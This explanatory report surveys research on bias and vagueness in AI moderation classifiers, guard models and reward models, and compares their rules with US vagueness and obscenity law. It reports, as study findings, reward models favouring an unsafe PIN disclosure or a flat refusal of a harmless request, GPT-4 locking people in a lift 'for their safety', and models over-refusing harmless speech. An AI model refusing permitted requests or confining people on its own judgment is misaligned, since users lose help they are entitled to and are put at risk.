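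Two members of the team then read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Of the hateful texts that the services missed, 19 to 28 percent were implicit, depending on the service, and another 8 to 15 percent used an unusual name for the targeted group. Among the harmless texts that OpenAI's service flagged, 15 percent were neutral mentions of a group, 10 percent were reclaimed slurs and 7 percent were dialect. The two readers thought another 10 percent were in fact hateful, so some of the false positives in the first table are errors in the labels.

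A classifier that relies on identity words makes two kinds of error. If it reacts to "gay", it will flag a man's description of his gay wedding and miss an insult that never uses the word. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. To reduce both, the builders would have to change what the classifier learns.

The classifiers missed hate against Latinx and Asian people more often, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of it. Which groups developers have in mind may also affect classifiers more generally. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that the seven systems Fasching and Lelkes tested agreed more on groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than on those defined by education, class and personal interests.

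### Moderation for generative AI

A chatbot's user may want help with a story rather than a short comment. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whose stories the filters would block. They collected plot summaries of films and television episodes and used the age ratings as labels, so that the system shouldn't flag the summary of a film rated PG-13 or milder. They therefore didn't have to hire labellers or use a standard written by an AI company. They combined the summaries with a test set from OpenAI and added a separate set of about 544,000 shorter texts, mostly online comments.

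The team tested Perspective, Google's service, OpenAI's service, the guard model Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude, a general model, with a moderation prompt that Anthropic publishes. They tagged the texts for nine identity groups and calculated how much worse each group fared than average:

speech suppression for a group = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

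A value of 1 means the system wrongly flags harmless texts about the group as often as harmless texts in general. For systems that return only scores, the team compared median scores instead. The measure excludes hateful texts, so a group's value doesn't rise just because people attack it more often.

The highest ratio was 5.05, for OpenAI on the summaries and other longer texts about men. OpenAI's overall false positive rate on the longer texts was only about 3 percent, so it wrongly flagged roughly 15 percent of those about men. Claude had a lower ratio for men, 2.96, but wrongly flagged more of the texts about them, about 25 percent, because its overall rate was about 8 percent.

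Texts about one group may also be longer or contain more slurs than texts about another. The team fitted a regression to separate these influences. Converted into odds, its results show how many times higher the odds of a wrongful flag were when a text concerned a particular group and the other measured features stayed the same:

| Subject of the text | Claude | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
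| Non-Christian religions | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Christianity | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LGBTQ people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| White people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Texts about non-Christian religions fared worst with all three systems. LGBTQ texts had higher odds with Llama Guard and OpenAI, but the effect for Claude was indistinguishable from zero.

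Texts about white people did worse than texts about non-white people, which is a less expected result. Subject matter may explain it. The researchers read 50 of the shorter texts that OpenAI had wrongly flagged and found that 42 were about politics, often in an argumentative tone. People who mention whiteness in a comment section are probably often arguing about racism. A similar problem affects the results for men, since violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged summaries and films about men may contain more of it. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the summaries whether a group's presence caused a flag.

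An older dataset made from templates, in which the same phrases recur with different identity terms, provided a better test of that. OpenAI had used similar templates to train its moderation model. On this test, the model's speech suppression was at or near zero for most groups, but 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBTQ people. Targeted training had apparently stopped the model from associating most identity words with abuse, but not words about sexual orientation, possibly because they resemble sexual content. On ordinary texts, the systems tended to flag material about both LGBTQ and straight people as sexual. They also tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm.

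Llama Guard scored 0.89 for LGBTQ terms on the templates, slightly better than average, but in the regression an LGBTQ subject doubled the odds of a wrongful flag. A guard model can evidently do well on isolated identity words and still make more mistakes on real texts about the same people, which developers would miss if they checked only the words.

### Reclaimed slurs and the missing right answer

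All these audits need labels that mark which texts are harmless. Members of a targeted group use reclaimed slurs among themselves in pride or solidarity, so asking group members is an obvious way to improve the labels for those slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. Their 21 raters came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six to nine of them labelled each set. The raters said whether a post was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

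The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Slur | Is it derogatory? | Report it, if the author is a member? | Report it, if the author is an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| B-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Agreement scores were low throughout. The last one may not reflect real disagreement, because alpha can fall to about zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and most raters may have wanted to report outsiders who use the n-word. That wouldn't explain all the other low scores.

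Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two raters gave opposite labels to a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about the slurs themselves. A trans rater explained in an interview that they didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Another distinguished the n-word ending in "-a" from the one ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice. The raters also had different native languages and had grown up with different slurs.

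For each post, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with the share of raters who would report it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the raters assumed that the author was Black and 0.14 if they assumed the author was not. Perspective's scores were thus closer to the raters' answers when they assumed an outsider had written the post. No post containing the n-word scored below 0.40. The gap for the f-word was about 0.3 whatever the raters assumed about the author, and for the b-word about 0.2, perhaps because the b-word is now so common in ordinary speech. One of Perspective's worst mistakes was on a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, in which the f-word was British slang for a cigarette.

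The sample is small, and the researchers don't claim that it represents the communities. But three speakers of African American English who worked on a different study, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), also disagreed with one another. When asked whether it would be appropriate for a language model to generate various texts with features of the dialect, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.19). They agreed no more than chance on whether a text was stereotypical. All three had studied linguistics or computational linguistics, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

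A classifier that reads only the text can't always judge reclaimed slurs correctly, because the correct verdict can depend on who wrote the post. Giving it the author's race or sexuality would require a system that identifies people by those traits, which Chance and colleagues oppose as a form of surveillance. Even if the author's identity were known, members of the targeted group would still disagree about what is harmful. Suppose two of six raters from that group would report a post. If the majority decides, the post is labeled harmless and any flag counts as a false positive, even though two raters would have welcomed it. If one objection is enough to label a post harmful, the same flag is correct. The false positive rate therefore depends on whose views count.

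A filter for training data scores posts by people whose identity is unknown, while a reward used in training scores text written by a model, which belongs to none of these communities. Always treating a chatbot as an outsider could be wrong when, for example, a Black novelist asks it for dialogue between two friends and wants the n-word in it. The raters' two questions don't cover that case.

### Dialect in reward models and training filters

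Developers also train chatbots with reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English. They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect. The program applied rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, such as dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"

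A good reward model should prefer the same answer in either version. All 17 models were less accurate on the dialect version, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some mistakes led a model to prefer a less safe answer. With the PIN question in mainstream English, one model preferred a refusal, but in the dialect it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as 1234. Other mistakes led a model to prefer a less helpful answer. When the question was where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a sympathetic answer in mainstream English and a flat refusal in the dialect.

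The reward models also gave answers in mainstream English higher scores than the rewritten ones, even when the prompt was in the dialect. This could be a bias against the dialect, or the models may have penalized awkward writing, since speakers had rated one part of the rewriting only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Results were more mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. But most of those texts were tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't usually score.

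It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in African American English. Mire and colleagues criticise reward models for steering conversations towards mainstream English, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) makes a related complaint in its title. But Mire's team also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect than when it used mainstream English. A reward model that understood the dialect but favoured mainstream replies might suit many of those users. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because it makes the reward less reliable for people who write in the dialect. Mire's team didn't train a chatbot with the reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished model is unknown.

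Filters for training data affect African American English earlier, before a model is trained. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on web texts that a program had classified as African American English or White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English texts scores that made removal more likely. The study compares average scores, so it doesn't show how many texts each filter would remove at a particular threshold.

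The word list used on C4, the collection of web pages discussed earlier, cut the number of documents in the dialect by 37 percent, from 447,032 to 280,604, by the team's count. It cut the whole collection by about 8 percent. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most frequent feature of the dialect before filtering but were much less common afterwards.

A weakness of this research is that it relies on a program that often misidentifies the dialect. When the three speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American English in only 45 percent of the texts that the program rated 0.5 to 0.6 likely to be in the dialect. Above 0.9, the share fell to 23 percent. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. The main comparison of filters used texts rated at least 0.8, so some of the texts the filters scored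 poorly were probably junk that any developer would want to remove.

Deas and colleagues also tested the 16 filters on texts whose origin they knew. Eleven were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. This is fairly encouraging, but such transcripts are rare on the web. The text that remains in the training data can also represent the dialect poorly. The speakers found features of the dialect in some of the filtered C4 texts, but thought 51 percent of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were corporate advertisements, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Relaxing the filters to admit more of the dialect might therefore admit more imitations of it, so the choice of sources matters as well as the threshold.

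### How far the findings apply to current guard models

None of these audits covers newer guard models such as Qwen3Guard or Nemotron 3, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to a guard model downloaded today. Dixon's and Sap's findings concern much older classifiers. Hartmann's team tested commercial services that can change without notice, and describes its results as a snapshot. Of the systems audited, Llama Guard is the closest to the guard models that developers now train with, but Proebsting and colleagues tested a version available in 2024, and Meta has since released others.

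The reliance on identity words is more likely to have survived. It appeared in services from different companies and in systems built in different ways, years after researchers had described the problem and possible remedies. OpenAI's experience with templates suggests that builders can reduce it if they try, so a developer can't assume that a new guard model has or lacks the fault.

For dialect, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two recent open chat models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but less often when the instructions imitated African American English. Their study didn't cover guard models. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests guard models and reports uneven performance across African languages, but it doesn't cover dialects of English. A developer who wants to know how a current guard model handles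 African American English would probably have to test it, preferably on text that speakers of the dialect wrote and labelled.

### What equal error rates would fix

It is natural to demand that a classifier have the same error rates for every group. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless texts and misses 20 percent of hateful ones, whichever group they mention. Suppose also that 300 of 1,000 texts about group A are hateful, compared with 50 of 1,000 about group B, because people attack A more often.

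| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
| Hateful texts missed | 60 of 300 | 10 of 50 |
| Share of flagged texts that are hateful | 77% | 30% |

If a classifier's error rates are equal across groups, a harmless text has the same chance of passing whichever group it mentions. If a developer uses the classifier to filter training data, harmless texts about groups A and B will keep their original proportions. This would correct the kind of loss that Proebsting and colleagues measured.

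But group A still faces six times as many missed attacks. A developer could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for texts about A, but this would also flag more harmless texts about A and make the error rates unequal again. For group B, most flags are mistakes, even though neither error rate is higher than for A. If a classifier makes both kinds of mistake and one group attracts more hate than the other, it can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags for the two groups.

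An average can also hide errors on the texts that matter most to a group. People who are often attacked quote the attacks, answer them and joke about them, and Hartmann's team found that services wrongly flag such replies. A classifier could have the same false positive rate for groups A and B because it rarely flags A's recipes and holiday plans, while still flagging many of A's answers to abuse. Most of these audits also sort texts by the group they mention, not by who wrote them. A classifier with equal error rates for texts about Black and white people could still flag more of what Black people write about the weather if they write it in African American English.

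## What the vagueness doctrine asks of a rule

Even a classifier with equal error rates for every group can leave people unsure what it forbids. American courts have heard the same complaint about laws for more than a century. Under the vagueness doctrine, they strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or if it invites officials to enforce it arbitrarily. The doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee that the government won't take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law".

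Courts often quote *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court explained what is wrong with vague laws. Richard Grayned was one of about 200 people who demonstrated beside an Illinois high school in support of its Black students. A court fined him $25 under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. In his appeal, the Supreme Court said that vague laws trap innocent people who had no warning. They also leave basic policy to police officers, judges and juries, who decide it case by case according to their own views. When a vague law touches on speech, people who are unsure of the boundary "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and give up lawful speech to be safe.

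Grayned lost this part of his case. The Court was uneasy about the words "tends to disturb", but Illinois courts had read a similar phrase to require an imminent threat. The ordinance also covered only deliberate acts next to a school in session, and anyone could judge a violation by its effect on normal school activity. Loose wording can therefore survive a vagueness challenge if its setting, its purpose and earlier interpretations narrow it enough.

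The doctrine limits governments, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains a model on a classifier's verdicts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that courts demand the most precision from criminal laws because the penalties are severe. A refused chatbot request is much less serious. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, a Texas Law Review article, notes that Justice Thomas has questioned the doctrine's constitutional legitimacy. But the harms listed in *Grayned* can occur whoever writes the rule, so they make a useful checklist for private rules too. The model has no right to notice, but its developer and the people who will use it have a reasonable claim to know what it will learn to avoid.

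### A rule against unethical content

The "unethical acts" category in Qwen3Guard's policy is a good test. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines it as "any immoral or unethical content or acts" and gives twelve examples, among them bias, insults, defamation and extremism. The definition ends with "other behaviors that while not illegal are still considered unethical", but doesn't specify who has to consider them unethical.

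The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law with a similar gap in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971). A student demonstrator and several pickets in a labour dispute had appealed against their convictions under a city ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". Ohio's highest court had held that "annoying" was a well-understood word and that a violation didn't depend on each complainant's sensitivity, but it never explained whose sensitivity did count. The Supreme Court reasoned that conduct that annoys some people doesn't annoy others, so the ordinance set no standard at all, rather than an imprecise one that people could still understand.

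"Unethical" is probably somewhat better than "annoying". People can give reasons for their ethical views and agree on a good deal, and the examples show that the category covers racist abuse. Three justices who dissented in *Coates* similarly argued that the ordinance was clear enough for cases such as assaulting people or blocking their way, because anyone should know that doing so will annoy them.

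The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had received a 15-year sentence under a law that punished people more heavily if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and the trial court had counted his conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The Supreme Court found the clause too vague, although some crimes clearly fell within it. It noted that it had struck down Cincinnati's ordinance even though spitting in someone's face would surely be annoying.

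The Court in *Johnson* was concerned that judges disagreed about what question to ask. Some looked only at the danger of the criminal act itself, for instance, while others considered what might happen later. The Court had interpreted the clause in four earlier cases without finding a test that worked for other crimes. Close cases didn't trouble the Court, since clear laws produce them too.

Qwen's category could easily cause the same kind of disagreement. Suppose a playwright asks a chatbot for a monologue by a bigoted character. One labeller might ask whether the text contains insults, another whether the author endorses them, and a third whether the text could harm anyone. They could agree on every fact about the monologue and still label it differently. Qwen's general principle is that an answer is unsafe if it delivers harmful information or advice, which supports the third labeller's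 test, but the category's own wording supports the first's.

It is also hard to infer from Qwen's examples what else belongs on the list. They run from threats and defamation, which are often illegal, to stereotypes and "misinformation regarding ethics", and the list then extends to other behaviour that is not illegal. The clause in *Johnson* had a similar problem. It followed a list of burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, which have little in common. Justice Scalia compared such drafting to a list of shades of red that includes navy blue.

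### Discretion

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court said the vagueness doctrine's requirement of guidelines for enforcement is more important than its requirement of notice. Police in California had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years, under a law that required people they stopped to provide "credible and reliable" identification. Prosecutors charged him twice, and he was convicted once. The Court struck the law down because it left each officer to decide whether the identification was good enough. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a list of acceptable documents might have saved the law.

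*Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) shows who is likely to suffer from such discretion. Police arrested two white women and two Black men for "prowling by auto" as they drove from a restaurant to a nightclub. The city's vagrancy ordinance also covered "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and people who used "juggling". The officers denied that race had influenced them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the ordinance gave the police almost unlimited discretion, which they could use against poor people, nonconformists and dissenters.

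A vague category gives similar discretion to whoever labels the training data. In Qwen's case, this was largely a group of earlier Qwen models voting on the labels. Builders also have a reason to prefer broad categories, because they miss less, and Qwen's policy lists "comprehensive coverage" of ethical concerns among its principles. *Papachristou* quotes an earlier justice, Felix Frankfurter, who wrote that drafters deliberately made vagrancy laws vague so that police could catch anyone they found undesirable. I see no sign that Qwen's team had such a motive, but a classifier can enforce a broad category unevenly without anyone intending it, as the audits of other classifiers found.

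Training does remove one kind of discretion. A police officer's decisions may vary with tiredness or a grudge, but a classifier with fixed settings returns the same result whenever it receives the same text. If such a classifier had checked Lawson's papers, the same papers would have passed at every stop or failed at every stop. That is fairer in one respect, but a consistent decision can still be arbitrary, as it would be if an officer stopped everyone in a red hat.

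### Staying away from the boundary

The danger that people will avoid lawful speech was central to *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made sending minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online a crime punishable by up to two years in prison for each violation, but defined neither term. The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) asked whether people could be confident that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape was legal. It struck down the provisions under the First Amendment and did not decide whether they were also too vague to satisfy due process.

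An unexplained refusal from a chatbot could have a similar effect on users. Someone whose question about sexual health is refused may conclude that the whole subject is off limits, even though a different wording would have gotten an answer.

A model can also avoid harmless speech, though not out of fear, if it has learned from a classifier's false positives or if researchers have trained it to stay clear of the boundary. A government can reassure a nervous speaker by publishing a clearer rule, but the model will keep refusing until someone retrains it.

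### What a classifier fixes and what it leaves

Vague laws tend to have unclear wording and unpredictable outcomes, and officials who enforce them may give no useful reasons. A classifier can fix some of these problems without fixing the others. The table compares the trained guard model with people who apply Qwen's written definition of unethical content.

| | People applying the definition | Qwen3Guard |
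|---|---|---|
| Is the written rule clear? | No | No, the definition is the same |
| Does the same text always get the same verdict? | No, raters differ | Yes, if the settings are fixed |
| Can a reader foresee the verdict on a new text? | Only in clear cases | Only in clear cases |
| Can someone find out the reason? | Yes, by asking the rater | No, only the label and the category |

Qwen3Guard gives a category of harm with its verdict, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a paper on the safety of Arabic language models. The playwright might therefore learn that the monologue is unsafe because it is "unethical". That is like a charge sheet that names the offence but not what the accused did. The guard model's rule is spread over as many as eight billion numbers, where nobody can read it.

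Experiments like those by Leu's and Hartmann's teams can recover some of the reasons for a classifier's verdict, but they require access to the classifier and a fair amount of work. Also, finding that the word "gay" raised the score explains the verdict without justifying it. A human moderator who gave that reason would probably have to withdraw the decision.

A classifier arguably gives better notice than any law, because anyone with a copy can check a text beforehand, whereas nobody could have asked Cincinnati's police in advance whether a gathering would annoy them. This helps developers considerably, since they can test thousands of examples before training. But each test covers only one text, and a small change of wording may reverse the result. Users of the finished model are worse off because they seldom know which classifier the developer used. Having to submit every sentence for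 approval is also much like needing a licence to speak. In a footnote to *Grayned*, the Court recalled that it had repeatedly condemned licensing laws that let officials impose their own preferences.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

A developer can't always defend a verdict by pointing to the classifier's accuracy, because another classifier with the same accuracy may reach the opposite verdict. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) examines this problem in the detection of toxic posts. It starts with one classifier, such as the one a company has deployed, and considers others that perform about as well on posts labelled by people. Statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The classifiers may differ only in the random numbers with which training began. The paper defines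 arbitrariness as the share of posts on which at least two of them conflict:

arbitrariness = posts that receive conflicting verdicts / all posts

As an idealised example of how large this share can become, suppose each classifier agrees with the human labels on 90 percent of posts and the classifiers make their mistakes independently.

| Classifiers compared | Posts that receive conflicting verdicts |
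|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, as Lee and colleagues found with Jev and Llama Guard 3, so the true shares would be lower. The measure also can't fall as the group grows, which makes a figure from ten classifiers hard to compare with one from two. Still, even two classifiers can disagree often enough to matter. If one flags a post and the other passes it, we can't use their accuracy to choose between the verdicts. What happens to the post then depends on which classifier the developer chose, perhaps for its price or speed.

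Human moderators are inconsistent too, and may well disagree more often. Even the three colleagues who labelled UnsafeBench agreed only moderately. But chance affects each human decision separately, so a person who is unlucky once may do better next time. With a classifier, chance enters when the developer chooses it, and everyone who later writes a similar text gets the same result. If the developer also trains a model on the classifier's verdicts, the choice affects people whose texts the classifier will never see.

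A classifier has an advantage over human moderators here, because its mistakes are consistent and therefore easier to find. Because a detector gives stable answers to thousands of pictures, auditors could measure how often it flags women. An audit of a hundred moderators with varying moods would need far more data. This advantage matters little unless somebody carries out the audit and the developer acts on it.

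### Reading AI principles as statutes

Developers who train a model on written principles instead of a classifier's fixed categories face the problem of interpretation more directly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. People write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise answers and to pick the better of two. Its choices provide the reward signal for training. The model therefore interprets the principles, as a judge would, and also applies them, as an official would.

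The principles can be very vague. One was to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". In a demonstration, He and colleagues told GPT-4 to run a lift under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. A couple who hadn't heard about a deadly epidemic and a lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let the couple out because keeping them there might do more harm. GPT-4 had changed its interpretation of what counted as harm under the same law.

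Courts can limit such shifts by following earlier decisions, applying accepted principles of interpretation and answering to higher courts, while legislatures and agencies can rewrite a law that causes trouble. He and colleagues find little of this in AI training. They borrowed two of these methods, rewriting principles that interpreters read differently and instructing the interpreters how to read them. In a test on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both methods made a panel of language models agree significantly more often.

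Rewriting also improves notice, because people can read the new text. Agreement within the panel is weaker evidence that the chosen reading is a good one. Language models may share assumptions that many people would reject, and instructions that make them all adopt one reading will raise agreement even if the drafters meant something else.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to measure how far a rule leaves people guessing. They give raters a set of concrete cases and ask of each whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. A rater who finds that the policy clearly permits the case counts as 1, one who finds that it clearly prohibits the case counts as 0, and one who can't say either counts as 0.5. If m is the raters' average, then

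disagreement about the case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

The policy's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases. If nine of ten raters think Qwen's policy permits the bigoted monologue and one thinks it prohibits it, the disagreement is 0.36. It reaches the maximum of 1 if the raters split evenly, and also if none of them can tell. Splitting the formula into two parts distinguishes these situations, which call for different remedies. The drafters should clarify a rule if no one can tell what it means, but they may have to choose between interpretations if each person is sure and they disagree.

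The ambiguity score depends on who the raters are, so the question in *Coates* of whose sensitivity counts comes up again. If the only rater were a classifier that always gave firm answers, the score would be 0 for any policy, even one that relied on the word "unethical".

Dong and colleagues mostly used language models in place of human raters. In one domain, university speech rules, the simulated scores corresponded fairly well to those from people. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked badly when the policy was written to sound decisive but divide its readers. A phrase such as "any immoral or unethical content", which sounds firm, may therefore be more ambiguous than a model would judge. The paper also cites work by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73 percent of the time. If they were choosing between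 two answers, guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) extends the comparison with courts, arguing that AI models increasingly act as judges. Caputo likens training data to precedent because both guide decisions in new cases through the pattern of old ones. The comparison fits safety classifiers well, except that judges, as Caputo notes, give reasons that later judges can use, while a label in a training set records only the outcome. A classifier trained on such labels can therefore easily pick up a pattern that no labeller would have accepted as a reason.

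### Rules and standards

Some vagueness is useful. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as speed limits, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A rule gives clearer notice but also catches cases its drafters would have exempted. The Congressional Research Service mentions a man who sat nude outside his tent at a campground where a regulation forbade conduct that "interferes with, impedes or disrupts" its use. A court found the regulation too vague in his case because ordinary people would disagree about whether it applied. A flat ban on nudity would have warned him, but it would also have covered a toddler in a paddling pool.

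NudeNet's list of body parts works like the flat ban, and Qwen's "unethical" category is a standard. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court accepted standards such as "substantial risk" in laws that apply them to what a defendant actually did. It objected to the clause in that case because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk. A guard model's judgment of a prompt falls between judging actual conduct and judging an imagined case. The model has the actual words but no information about who is asking or what will happen next, so it relies on what similar words usually meant in its training data.

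Vague drafting is also supposed to help people agree on a text. Legislators can each vote for the meaning they prefer, which He and colleagues describe as one of its attractions. Dong's team found no such effect in two large public discussions. More ambiguous statements didn't attract broader support, and they seemed to weaken strong agreement rather than win over opponents. Public comments aren't negotiated laws, so this doesn't refute the idea, but it gives the writers of AI policies less reason to be vague.

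He and colleagues accept that a flexible standard can be better than a rigid rule, but they argue that its value depends on institutions that guard against misreading. A court can hear why a case is unusual, explain its decision and depart from an earlier reading, and a higher court can reverse it. A trained classifier's line is as fixed as a speed limit, but people can't read it on a sign. To get the benefits of a standard, a developer would need people who examine disputed verdicts, give reasons for upholding or reversing them, and have the authority to change the labels and retrain the model.

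## What obscenity tests ask that a nudity classifier does not

The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, so American governments may ban it. Courts have therefore had to distinguish it from the nudity, sex scenes and pornography that people may lawfully publish. Their tests include several criteria that a nudity classifier doesn't measure.

### From Hicklin to Miller

In the nineteenth century, American courts settled on an obscenity test from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin*. Candeub (2026) recounts in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* that a publication was obscene under this test if it might "deprave and corrupt" the people most easily influenced by it. The test therefore restricted all readers according to the likely effect on the most impressionable ones. States used it against novels by Theodore Dreiser and D. H. Lawrence, but some judges began to move away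 from it in the 1930s.

The Supreme Court replaced the older obscenity test in *Roth v. United States* (1957), while upholding the conviction of a New York bookseller. Under the new test, a work was obscene if the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that its dominant theme, taken as a whole, appealed to "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. A prosecutor could no longer condemn a novel for one passage or for its effect on the most sensitive reader.

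The justices struggled to apply their own test. *Imagine a Community* (Albert, 2023) reports that 13 cases between 1957 and 1968 produced 54 separate opinions, and that the justices gathered in the basement to watch the films in dispute. One such case was *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), about a cinema manager who had shown a French film. Justice Potter Stewart declined to define the hard-core pornography that he thought a state could ban, but wrote, "I know it when I see it", and added that this film did not qualify. His famous line never became a legal test. In 2025, the majority of an 11th Circuit panel wrote that it is "not, in fact, the law" in *HM Florida-ORL, LLC v. Governor of Florida*, a case about drag shows.

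The current test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- An average person, judging by the community's current standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

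Justice William Brennan, who had written *Roth*, had given up on such tests by then. Dissenting in another case on the same day, he argued that no wording could separate obscenity from protected speech clearly enough to give people fair notice. Stewart, who had said he knew obscenity when he saw it, joined the dissent, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* points out.

### Miller's questions and a classifier's answers

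| What *Miller* asks | What a nudity classifier has instead |
|---|---|
| What would the average person think? | A few raters' labels, or the way somebody sorted pictures from the web |
| Which community's standards apply? | No named community |
| Is the sexual conduct patently offensive? | A body part, or similarity to a stored concept |
| What is the work like as a whole? | One image |
| Does the work have serious value? | Nothing |

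A medical guide might include a photograph of a woman checking her breasts for lumps. The guide doesn't appeal to prurient interest, a self-examination isn't sexual conduct, and the guide has scientific value. Any one of these reasons would protect it. But NudeNet detects an exposed breast, so a team that counts exposed breasts as unsafe would flag the photograph. The Supreme Court wrote in 1975 that "all nudity cannot be deemed obscene even as to minors".

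Because a work must fail all three parts of *Miller*, each part gives a harmless work another chance. Developers who combine detectors often do the reverse. Aubin and colleagues removed a picture from MONET if any of three detectors flagged it. Suppose that each of three checks wrongly goes against 10 percent of harmless pictures, and that their errors are independent:

- If a picture is unsafe only when all three checks go against it, the false positive rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.
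- If one check is enough, the rate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27 percent.

The first rule also misses more unsafe pictures. Jurors disgusted by a picture may be slow to see any value in it, so their answers aren't independent and *Miller* protects less than the arithmetic suggests. But *Miller*'s structure favours publication when the parts conflict, whereas MONET's favours removal.

### Whose community?

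*Miller* rejected a national standard because the country was "simply too big and too diverse" for one. The law is vague about the community standard used instead. The Court held in 1974 that a judge needn't tell jurors exactly which area their community covers, and that jurors need no expert evidence about its views. Twelve jurors are a small panel, like the raters behind a classifier, but they at least come from the area, hear both sides and judge the specific work in dispute.

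Local standards became harder to defend when publishers moved online. A magazine distributor could avoid strict places by not mailing anything there, but a website reaches all of them. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), a challenge to a federal law that barred commercial websites from showing minors harmful sexual material. The Court held that the law's reliance on community standards did not by itself make it unconstitutional. Two justices favoured a national standard for the internet. Justice John Paul Stevens warned that community standards, which had once protected speakers, would now be used against them, because the least tolerant community could set the limit for everyone.

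Albert describes how two federal appeals courts disagreed over whether to judge online obscenity by a national standard. The Ninth Circuit required one in 2009, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected that view a year later. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

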